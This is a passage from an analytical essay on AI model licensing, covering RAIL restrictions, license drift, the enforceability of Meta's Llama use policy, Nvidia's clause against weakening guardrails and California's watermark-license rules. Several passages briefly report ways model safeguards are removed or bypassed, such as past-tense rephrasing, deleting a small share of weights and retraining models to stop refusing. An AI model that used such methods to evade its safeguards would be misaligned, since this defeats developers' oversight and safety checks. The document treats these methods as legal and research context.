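The figures do not prove that much, because a project's license does not have to match its model's. For example, a programmer might publish a fifty-line script under MIT that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face and uses it to summarize emails. The MIT license covers only the script. The programmer has not copied BLOOM or claimed to relicense it, and anyone who runs the script gets the model from a page that shows its original license. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an application's code may have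 a different license, so long as the application includes the model's terms.

The scan could detect several licenses in one project, so the 0.4% figure suggests that very few projects included the model's terms anywhere. Some may not have been required to. Under BigScience's license, a project that contains the weights or runs the model for visitors to a website clearly has to pass on the license's bans, but a script that only fetches the model from its original source probably does not.

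The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licenses conflict. When the researchers applied two older sets of rules to the same step, they got violation rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. They reasonably object that the older rules ignore terms specific to AI licenses. But 109,214 of their 128,568 violations pair an ML license with a permissive one, and without those pairings the rate would be about 5%. Their results do show that later developers can miss earlier restrictions. A developer who copies the email script and reads only its MIT license will not learn that BLOOM's license bans medical advice.

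Retrained models test whether developers pass on a RAIL's restrictions, as they must, since a retrained model is a derivative under any RAIL that allows derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to compare retrained models with the models they came from. The license changed in about 15% of 320,065 such pairs. The changes were mostly from restrictive licenses, including the Gemma and Llama licenses and several OpenRAILs, to permissive or copyleft ones. Developers who replaced Gemma's license most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's license required them to pass its terms on.

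Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers want openness more than they fear legal action. Their data come from labels that uploaders fill in, and some uploaders may have picked Apache 2.0 out of habit while leaving the original license file in place. The 15% also includes harmless changes, such as from MIT to Apache 2.0. But the RAIL Initiative says nobody may release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under an open-source license, so a change from OpenRAIL to MIT is hard to defend.

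When a model is uploaded without its license's restrictions, the RAIL Initiative advises licensors to contact the uploader first, in case the change was a mistake, and then to ask the hosting site to take the model down. A takedown is much cheaper than a lawsuit, and anyone who notices a missing restriction can report it. However, a takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

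### Vague terms and missing enforcers

Critics have objected to the wording of the bans from the start. The blogger Leigh Dodds, in *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI*, asks who decides what counts as "untrustworthy information", a phrase from one of Contractor and colleagues' sample clauses. SonarSource's reviewer points out that criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, not including the court decisions that interpret them. A one-page version will forbid some harmless uses and allow some harmful ones.

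BLOOM's first license restricted a harmless use by requiring people to disclose that text was machine-generated. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread that a BigScience member opened, a researcher complained that this affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A label would largely defeat that purpose. More generally, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* says that users with a harmless purpose should ask the licensor for an exception, but this works only while the licensor is still around to answer.

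The license also does not make clear who can enforce its bans, which each developer must include as "an enforceable provision" in later agreements. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him. He cannot tell from the text whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether the company would have to. Whether Mitchell himself could sue is close to the question in the Vizio case. He would let the people harmed enforce the bans and would require developers to report suspected violations to those upstream.

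Dodds doubts that better drafting would help much, since bad actors ignore licenses and most of the damage may be done before the owner finds out. The RAIL Initiative concedes that the restrictions alone may not be enough once a model is public, but it argues that the possibility of enforcement still deters people. Contractor and colleagues add that companies' lawyers check license terms before approving software, so many companies will obey without a lawsuit.

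SonarSource's reviewer thinks both sides are right, but about different users. Hospitals and makers of medical devices have large compliance teams, so a ban on medical advice will probably affect what they do, while serial harassers do not read license agreements. A RAIL is therefore probably more useful against careless deployment by established organizations than against deliberate misuse, which is the greater worry with the most capable models.

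Even licensors who want to enforce a RAIL have trouble detecting violations. McDuff and colleagues note that existing tools can find RAIL-licensed code in a project but are poor at identifying how it is used. They suggest hidden markers in models and their outputs, along with public forums for complaints. They expect that without such tools, some developers will weaken a model's abilities in risky areas before release. Weakening the model works even on people who never read the license, though someone with the weights may be able to train the abilities back in.

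### Too many licenses

Even supporters of Responsible AI Licenses worry about the proliferation of different versions. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licenses dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some restricted medical or military uses. One of the four developers they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing license because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. The problem grows when developers combine models, since the result will usually have to follow the stricter set of restrictions.

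Under the proposed "standardized customization", developers choose from a menu of clauses with fixed wording. The license generator works this way, but its 15 optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, not counting the choice of what the license covers. Fixed wording still lets lawyers recognize a clause they have already studied, and it makes the licenses easier to search by computer.

### Whether a RAIL is open source

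The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor, for example by banning military or medical use. The RAIL Initiative agrees that its licenses are not open source under this definition, but calls OpenRAILs "open" because anyone may use, change and sell the material for any purpose the license does not ban.

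Some people hoped that the definition of open source would change for AI. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* describes a proposed panel on whether the existing definition was adequate for AI systems and could include use restrictions. The organization's Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, kept the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so RAILs still do not meet it.

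The GPL forbids further restrictions, so developers cannot add RAIL terms to other people's GPL code. Use restrictions on data can also limit how developers license models trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under a license with use restrictions. It later moved Dolma to an open data license, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0, according to McDuff and colleagues.

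In the European Union, the meaning of "open source" also affects a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. It exempts companies that publish the weights under a free and open-source license allowing access, use, modification and distribution. The act itself does not settle whether a license that bans a few uses qualifies.

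Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a license does not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. But the guidelines allow specific, proportionate safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A license that bans only a short list of grave misuses could therefore qualify. It is less clear whether BigScience's license would, because it bans all medical advice and any violation of applicable law, however minor.

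Companies that qualify for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Choosing a permissive license over a RAIL would therefore not remove the documentation duties for the largest open models.

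### Developers who dropped the restrictions

Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open-source license and then back to a RAIL, according to McDuff and colleagues. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a list of banned uses, but a month later it released R1, the model that made it famous, under the MIT license. McDuff and colleagues think companies are unsure about these clauses partly because no court has tested them.

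Other leading developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also chosen permissive terms. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that year under the MIT license with an added requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. Google prohibited certain uses of its earlier Gemma models but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. A company that trains Gemma 4 to stop refusing dangerous requests can publish the result without breaking the license, as long as it keeps the notices and marks the files it changed.

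## Meta's use policy and the enforcement of use restrictions

Meta dropped use restrictions from its newest open-weight model a few months after Google did. In August 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Those licenses still cover the Llama models, which Meta published between 2023 and 2025. People have openly broken the license terms, and Meta could easily afford to sue.

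### What the Llama terms forbid

The Llama license requires every user to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids creating malware and activities that could kill or injure people, including military uses, espionage, illegal weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats most of this list. Meta also prohibits harassment, disinformation and practicing a profession such as medicine without a license.

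In the policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta added a ban on intentionally removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", or helping someone else to do so. A developer who trains Llama 3.2 to stop refusing dangerous requests therefore breaks Meta's terms even if nobody misuses the resulting model. BigScience's license has no such ban.

Other terms have little to do with safety. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate license from Meta, and this kind of limit disqualifies a model from the European Union's open-source exemption. Under the policies for several later versions, Meta also withholds its image-handling models from people and companies based in the EU. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that someone who lives in the EU but works for a foreign company may use these models at work but not for personal projects.

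The FAQ also gives an example of the infrastructure ban. An electric company that manages the city of Burlington's grid may not use Llama to help manage it, though a company that operates critical infrastructure may use the model for unrelated work. Researchers, government agencies and others can ask Meta for an exception, which it considers case by case.

Meta has put the same terms on safety tools. Its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, including the use policy, covered Llama Guard 3, a classifier that developers run beside a chatbot to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Read literally, the policy would stop the Burlington company from using Llama Guard to check advice from another developer's model before it reached the people running the grid. Meta may never have intended this, but a cautious lawyer would notice it. The license also requires anyone who distributes a model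 trained on Llama's output to begin that model's name with "Llama". A rival lab might well avoid training its own classifier on Llama Guard's labels for this reason. If Meta wanted other companies to screen their models' replies, these terms made that less likely.

### Takedown notices and a public rebuke

Meta tried to control copies of Llama before it had written the use policy. In February 2023 it offered the original model's weights to approved researchers for noncommercial work, and within about a week someone posted them online. Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to sites that hosted unofficial copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

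A takedown notice costs little unless someone disputes it. If the person who posted the material files a formal objection, the site can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the notice goes to court. In court, Meta would have had to persuade a judge that copyright covers model weights, and a loss would have weakened every later Llama license.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and contrary to its use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model. A few days later, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to the policy's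 ban on military use.

The military ban therefore affected organizations that were willing to ask Meta for permission. American contractors needed Meta's consent before they could safely build on Llama, but the ChatBIT researchers already had the weights and could use them without asking.

Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its developers published a paper about it. Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or how the model responds unless they send Meta the text or publish it. Even companies that can monitor their users disclose little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all 10 of the leading developers it examined published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

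### Whether anyone owns the weights

Eight months before the ChatBIT report, Meta cited its use policy to a US agency that was asking about the risks of open models. Henderson and Lemley argue, starting from ownership, that courts might not enforce such policies, and they warn policymakers not to rely on them.

The US Copyright Office requires a human author for copyright registration. In 2023 guidance, it compared a person who prompts an AI model to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, because the model determines how the instructions are carried out. On this view, the developer does not own the model's output either, and most developers do not claim to. Several assign any rights they might have in it to the user.

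Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The weights also work as instructions for turning an input into an output, so a court could class them as a procedure or method of operation, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright protection.

The best argument that copyright covers model weights is that it already covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which no human writes or reads. Someone who downloads Llama also copies the whole file, whereas many of the cases denying protection to functional features of software involved people who copied a small part and wrote the rest themselves. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a human wrote line by line. Weights have no such human-written original.

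A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, but gathering everything available on the internet is hardly an original selection. A lab would have a better claim to its own set of 10,000 human-written examples of how to refuse dangerous requests. To extend that claim to the trained model, it would have to show that the model was substantially similar to the examples. A model that has learned to refuse usually does not contain them in any recognizable form, so the lab's copyright in the safety data might not cover the safer model.

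Henderson and Lemley also consider a trick in which a developer makes a model memorize text that the developer owns, then claims copyright in any copy of the model. They doubt that any company would try it, because authors suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their books.

Copyright covers the software that loads and runs the weights more clearly than it covers the weights themselves. But this software is fairly simple, and other programs can do the same job, so a user can avoid its license by switching to one of them.

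### Contracts without copyright

Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract law. American courts usually enforce online terms if the site gives users reasonable notice of them, and Meta asks people to accept its license before they download Llama from the official source. Many other copies don't require this step. Henderson and Lemley point to a page that ran a Stable Diffusion model without showing any terms, and license drift produces many more such cases.

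Suppose Alice accepts Meta's terms, trains Llama 3.2 to write fraudulent emails and posts the altered weights under a new name without a license. Bob downloads them and starts defrauding people. Meta has a contract with Alice, who broke it by removing the safety measures, but it has none with Bob. Meta could sue Bob for copying the weights without permission if it owned a copyright in them, but otherwise it may have no claim against him.

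Meta could also struggle to get a useful remedy from Alice, because the people who received the emails, not Meta, suffered most of the loss. A court might order Alice to take down the weights, but Bob would still have his copy.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even the claim against Alice could fail because of preemption, since the copyright statute expressly displaces state rights that are equivalent to copyright. Vizio tried this defense, but it failed because the duty to supply source code was an extra element beyond a right to stop copying.

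Courts disagree about whether a promise counts as an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that came with a database on disc and prohibited commercial use. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. Several other appeals courts follow this approach, and Meta's terms would probably survive under it.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in a 2022 case about song lyrics. The website Genius accused Google of breaching the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for infringement. The court dismissed its contract claim as an attempt to use a contract to control copying. A developer that does not own its model's output is in much the same position when it forbids competitors to train on that output.

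The material's lack of copyright does not help the developer avoid preemption. Henderson and Lemley note that preemption generally extends to unprotected material of a kind that copyright deals with, such as the facts in a book. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress had left free for everyone.

A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup held that X's contract claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, even apart from the statute's express rule. X had only a nonexclusive license to its users' posts but was trying to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have overridden fair use and restricted material that nobody owns, such as usernames. Alsup stressed that X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions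 of people, not negotiating a deal with another company. Model licenses also set standard terms for anyone who wants the model.

Safety terms are more likely to survive a legal challenge than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating people protects their privacy and reputation, so a court could easily distinguish it from a rule against copying. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a group that uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its own reputation, not to the copying of text. Henderson and Lemley think narrow, specific safety terms might survive, though Alsup's approach could threaten even these.

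By the same reasoning, Meta's ban on removing safety measures is more open to legal challenge than its ban on disinformation. Removing a safeguard means modifying the model, which strengthens Meta's case if copyright covers the weights. If copyright does not cover them, a contract claim over modification looks like a substitute for copyright. The clause most relevant to safety may therefore be among the easier ones to challenge.

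### Hacking and circumvention laws

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) provides for takedown notices and also prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could argue that a model's trained refusals are such a measure, and that someone who tricks or retrains the model to get around them has broken the law.

Henderson and Lemley think this would probably fail. The statute protects locks on copyrighted works, and anyone with the weights already has access to the whole model. Refusals are also very weak locks. Users have got past them by putting a request in the past tense, and sometimes by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task. The Copyright Office similarly concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails was not circumvention under this law.

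The other statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Some courts used to apply it to people who had permission to use a website but broke its rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people with lawful access do not exceed it just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some legal scholars think that removing a model's safeguards might still count as unauthorized access to the abilities they block. This argument is hard to accept for Llama, since Meta gives users every part of the model, and removing its safeguards is like deleting an image filter from a program on one's own computer, which is not unauthorized access.

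### Where the terms could still hold

Much of this argument depends on American law. The EU gives database makers a separate right based on their investment that does not require creativity, and the United States has no equivalent. But a model's weights are probably not a database in the legal sense, because the individual numbers mean little on their own. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. That rule would answer the objection about authorship but not the one about function, and the British government has consulted on abolishing it. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that copyright covers weights in Canada or the EU either.

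Contract law provides the stronger reply from abroad. Preemption comes from the American division between federal and state law, so a European court would not apply it. In a 2015 case about a website that had collected Ryanair's flight data, the EU's highest court held that EU database law does not stop the owner of a database from limiting its use by contract when neither copyright nor the database right protects it. A European company that accepted a model's terms would therefore have trouble arguing that they are unenforceable just because nobody owns the weights. The terms would still not bind a stranger like Bob, who never accepted them.

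Meta's best case in the United States would be against a company that accepted the license directly and then broke a narrow use restriction, in a court that follows *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley accept that a developer might win such a case. They also mention research showing that people feel they should honor a contract even if the law would not enforce it, and business customers may comply to avoid a long lawsuit.

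Developers that keep their weights private can enforce their rules without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot for voters that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta kept the weights private when it released Muse Spark in 2026. Meta can close the account of a Muse Spark customer who breaks its rules, but it has no equivalent power over someone who downloaded Llama.

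### The enforcement record

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no model creator that had sought damages or an injunction under its use restrictions. They repeated this in the version of their article that the *Indiana Law Journal* published in 2025. Developers had plenty of opportunities to enforce their terms, since many people were using open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent, which the terms of nearly all these models would forbid.

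The legal doubts are only part of the explanation. Most AI companies trained their models on material from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms. A developer that won a strong ruling on its own terms of use would give those websites a precedent to use against it. Meta's interests are mixed, since it trains models on public data but also sues companies that collect data from Facebook and Instagram. It lost one of those cases in January 2024, when a judge held that its terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages without logging in.

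More recent disputes have mostly been about competition. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of breaching its terms by using its models' answers to copy the models' abilities. It called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers (Fortune (2026)). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). These responses relied more on detection and political pressure than on the contracts. A smaller suit over a model's use restrictions could have gone unnoticed since 2024, especially in a state court, and a private arbitration would be even harder to find.

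Henderson and Lemley predicted that companies would enforce their bans on competition before their safety terms. A company loses money when a rival copies its model, but it may lose very little when a stranger uses the model to harass someone. This is a weakness of relying on private contracts for safety, even if courts uphold them.

Companies do sue to enforce limits on use that they negotiated with a known customer. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed its data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Fastcase later accused Alexi of using the data beyond what their agreement allowed, ended the license, and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. In December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement while the case went on, according to the law firm Proskauer. Fastcase knew who had its data and had a signed agreement with them, but Meta usually has neither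 advantage over someone who gets Llama from an unofficial copy.

### Suits that did not rest on a model license

Public officials can act against misuse without relying on a license. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city sought an injunction and civil penalties under California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue businesses for practices that break other laws. It cited state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child sexual abuse images. The city did not have to prove that anyone owned the models or that the websites had agreed to any terms.

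In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people it accused of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and generate harmful images. Its claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the DMCA, trademark law and a federal racketeering law, along with trespass and interference with contracts under Virginia law. The stolen credentials made the hacking claim much stronger than a complaint about broken terms of use. Someone who runs Llama on their own computer needs no credentials, so Meta could not bring the same claim.

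Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because a statute applies to everyone and goes through a public process. They acknowledge that the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private company may be able to prohibit by contract.

### The effect on safety research

Use restrictions may discourage careful researchers more than criminals. University researchers usually have to take license terms seriously, and some safety research requires breaking them. Henderson and other researchers found that they could remove the safeguards of Llama 2 models by deleting about 3% of the weights, which is important to know for anyone who depends on those safeguards. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.2 would violate the policy that Meta introduced with that model, which prohibits intentionally removing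 safety measures. Henderson and Lemley note that the policy has no exception for good-faith research.

Other companies' terms have caused similar worries. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, it would "come find You" and collect. The company removed the threat after researchers testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted pictures complained that it discouraged such work.

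In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body approve them in advance. Companies could reasonably worry that people caught misusing a model would claim to be researchers. Advance approval and disclosure rules would make that harder, though they would also slow some legitimate work.

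Only the legal promise matters for a model that researchers can download, since they do not need an account to run it. Meta could have made the promise by adding a sentence to the clause on safety measures. It would have given up little, because it has rarely been able to see who removes those measures. Without that sentence, a careful researcher has to ask Meta for an exception before testing how well its safeguards work.

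## License terms that forbid removing safeguards

Meta put its ban on removing safety measures in a use policy that accompanies the Llama license. Nvidia wrote a stricter ban into a license for its AI models. Anyone who weakened a model's safeguards automatically lost the right to use it. Nvidia has since left this clause out of its main open licenses. California required license terms for one kind of safeguard, then rewrote the rule less than two months after it took effect.

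### Nvidia's guardrail clause

The first version of Nvidia's Open Model License is dated June 14, 2024, the day the company released its Nemotron-4 340B language models. It let anyone use, change and sell a licensed model. It banned illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance but had no rule about safeguards.

Nvidia's license of January 6, 2025 for Cosmos included a term against removing safeguards. Cosmos is a family of models that generate video for developing robots and other machines. Under the license, a user's rights "will automatically terminate" if the user bypasses, disables or circumvents a safety guardrail "contained in the Model", or reduces its efficacy. Nvidia's April 2025 version kept the same wording.

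In October 2025 Nvidia softened the clause to let users remove a guardrail if they had a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". Less than two months later, the company released a new license for Nemotron models that omitted both the clause and the duty to follow Nvidia's ethics terms. The new license was also irrevocable. Nvidia reused nearly the same text for its general Open Model Agreement in April 2026.

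| Date of text | License | Models | Rule on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2024 | Open Model License | Nemotron-4 340B | None |
| January 6, 2025 | Open Model License | Cosmos 1.0 | Rights end if the user bypasses or weakens a guardrail |
| April 28, 2025 | Open Model License | Any model Nvidia released under it | Same |
| October 24, 2025 | Open Model License | Cosmos-Reason2, among others | Same, unless a substantially similar guardrail is in place |
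| December 15, 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | Nemotron models | None |
| April 2, 2026 | Open Model Agreement | Any model Nvidia releases under it | None |

Nvidia does not explain these changes in the licenses. In May 2026 it announced that future Cosmos and Nemotron models, and two other families, would use OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license written for AI models. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, said the move would help establish "a simpler, more consistent standard", according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which publishes the license. The announcement does not mention guardrails. Some users had disliked the clause, and a user called __JockY__ described the old wording as risky in a post comparing the old and new licenses. There is no evidence that such complaints influenced Nvidia's decision, and other developers were moving to permissive licenses in the same period.

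Nvidia did keep another kind of automatic termination. In every version, users lose their license if they sue anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model, and the December 2025 text extended this to lawsuits over the model's output. Even an "irrevocable" license could therefore end automatically, but Nvidia kept this only to discourage lawsuits. Its more restrictive Community Model License still forbids bypassing or weakening guardrails.

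### What counts as weakening a safeguard

Nvidia's clause was broad enough to apply to a company that kept a safety check but raised its threshold until the check never triggered. It covered reducing a guardrail's efficacy as well as removing the guardrail, and it expressly covered a guardrail's "hyperparameter", a setting that a person chooses, such as that threshold.

But a filter can also be too strict, and the clause made any loosening a breach. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful videos and 10% of harmless ones, and a company adjusts it to block 94% of the harmful videos and 2% of the harmless ones. If the company generates 10,000 videos, 100 of them harmful, the new setting lets through one more harmful video and 792 more harmless ones. Many people would call that a better filter, but under the January 2025 text, the company would have reduced the filter's efficacy against harmful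 videos and probably lost its license.

A company could also lose its license by accident. Training a model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals, and Nvidia's license encouraged users to make their own versions. Meta's ban applies only to intentional removal of safety measures. Nvidia's ban had no such limit, so a company that never tested its retrained model for safety might not know it had broken the license.

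The phrase "any technical limitation" was even looser. Nvidia's page for one Cosmos model lists, under "Technical Limitations", that the model may not follow its video input accurately. Read literally, the license would penalize a developer for fixing this. A sensible court would reject that reading because the phrase appears in a list of security and safety mechanisms, but a company's lawyers would still have to decide which other limits counted.

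It was also unclear whether a safeguard had to be part of the model for the license to cover it. Cosmos came with a separate package, described in Nvidia's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail*, which includes a filter for unsafe video and another that blurs faces. A user could argue that this package was not "contained in" the video model. Nvidia seems to have anticipated this argument, since it calls the package "the safety guardrail for this model" on the model's page. The license also defined "Model" to include software and documentation, so Nvidia would probably have won the argument.

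People had ordinary reasons to leave the package out. Judging by Nvidia's memory figures, it took up about 17 gigabytes of graphics memory alongside the smaller video model, and many consumer graphics cards have 24 gigabytes or less. Nvidia let users move the package out of graphics memory when it wasn't needed, without disabling it, but someone with a small computer might well have found it simpler to leave it out.

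Even Nvidia's summaries of the clause differ. The page for *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* has a shortened version that mentions bypassing or disabling a guardrail but not reducing its efficacy. An Nvidia system card for the Cosmos models restates the older rule, without the exception for a similar guardrail.

### A hospital and a developer

Suppose a hospital runs an Nvidia language model with a filter that withholds information about lethal drug doses. Its pharmacists need this information to catch prescribing errors, so the hospital turns the filter off for staff who log in as pharmacists and records every question they ask. A developer elsewhere retrains the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the altered weights online.

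Under the January and April 2025 versions of Nvidia's license, both immediately lost their rights because they had weakened a guardrail, although the hospital had probably made its patients safer.

The October exception was written for users like the hospital. Its definition of a guardrail includes an "authentication mechanism", so the pharmacists' login counts as one. Whether a login is "substantially similar" to a content filter is less clear. The two work differently, but both keep dangerous information from people who might misuse it, and the login suits a hospital better. The hospital would have a good case but could not be certain of winning.

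Nvidia did not say who decides whether a replacement is similar enough. In practice the user decides first, and Nvidia can later challenge that decision in court. The license set no test for the replacement and no procedure for getting Nvidia's approval in advance. A lab writing such a clause could avoid much of this uncertainty by naming a test set and a minimum score. The hospital could then check whether its replacement complied before changing anything, as long as the test covered its kind of use.

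A developer who removed the refusals and put nothing in their place would still have lost all rights in October. But the exception let the developer get around the clause by publishing the retrained model with a separate filter and calling the filter a substantially similar guardrail. Anyone who downloaded the two could then run the model without the filter. That person might not have broken Nvidia's license, because the clause protected guardrails in Nvidia's own model and the filter came from the developer. The license also let people release their modified models under different terms and did not expressly require them to pass on the guardrail clause, whereas a RAIL requires them to pass on its bans.

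Since December 2025, Nvidia's licenses for new Nemotron models have let both the hospital and the developer go ahead. The developer only has to include the license and keep the required notices. These terms also apply to safety tools. A database of license texts links Nvidia's Nemotron license to Nemotron-3-Content-Safety, a model that screens content. A company can adjust this model to its own needs without asking a lawyer what counts as reduced efficacy, which makes the model easier to adopt but also allows the company to weaken it until it lets almost everything through.

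### Detecting a breach and ending the license

Nvidia would have learned about the developer's model if somebody had noticed the upload. Developers who remove refusals often say so in the model's name or description because that attracts users. Nvidia would probably never have learned about the hospital, because the license did not require users to report changes or allow Nvidia to inspect their systems. If a company offers a modified model as an online service, outsiders can send it dangerous requests and see how it responds. A harmful response would not show whether the company had weakened the safeguards or they had been weak from the start.

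Automatic termination makes breaches even harder to see. Nvidia did not have to notify users who lost their licenses, so nobody can count them. Under GPLv3, a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice gets the license back permanently. Nvidia's clause had no equivalent, so a company that weakened a filter and later restored it would still have no license unless Nvidia agreed to a new one.

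Once Nvidia's license ended, a user no longer had permission to copy, modify or distribute the model. If copyright covers model weights, Nvidia could then sue for infringement or ask a website to take down a public copy. Users would still have their own copies, which the license did not require them to delete.

Nvidia's clause was better drafted than Blizzard's ban on bots in the World of Warcraft case. Nvidia stated that all the rights it granted were "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, so a court would have little reason to read the clause as a mere promise. For the video models, Nvidia also asked people to accept the license with a click before downloading, which helps prove that a contract exists.

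The same case could still have caused Nvidia trouble. The license sent most disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where federal judges must follow Ninth Circuit precedent. The developer who retrained the model had modified it, which is one of the owner's exclusive rights, but a user who ran the video model without its separate filter had modified nothing and might only have broken a contract. Nvidia could have replied that the user's license had ended, so each later run made an unauthorized copy in the computer's memory. But that is close to the argument Blizzard lost, and a judge could well reject it.

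### California's license mandate

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires license terms for one safeguard, a hidden label called a latent disclosure. Companies that offer large generative AI systems must put this label in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. The label identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and includes a unique identifier. The original act applied to systems that had more than a million monthly users and were publicly accessible in California.

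Companies that licensed a system with a labeling ability to others had to require licensees to keep that ability. Once a company knew that a licensee had removed it, the company had 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

Much of the license term the act required was clearer than Nvidia's clause, because it is easier to check whether a system can still label its images than whether a guardrail has become less effective. The act also gave companies a reason to enforce the term. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted separately, so a company that ignored a known breach for 30 days could owe $150,000. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels could all sue, and could also seek a court order against a licensee who kept using a system after losing the license.

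The act was due to take effect in January 2026, but legislators postponed it to August 2. Its revocation rule was in force for 59 days. SB 1000 took effect when it was enacted on September 30 and replaced the rule with a system of notices and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

A company that licenses out a system must now tell the licensee about its duties under the act. If the company knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or notify the licensee of the violation. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and making it available, and must report back. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the company must tell the attorney general.

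SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so the act now covers small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the bill as introduced did not amend the penalties section, so the $5,000 penalty probably still applies.

There seem to have been no enforcement actions under the act so far. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, but the suit concerned cybersecurity incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

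### Revoking an open-source license

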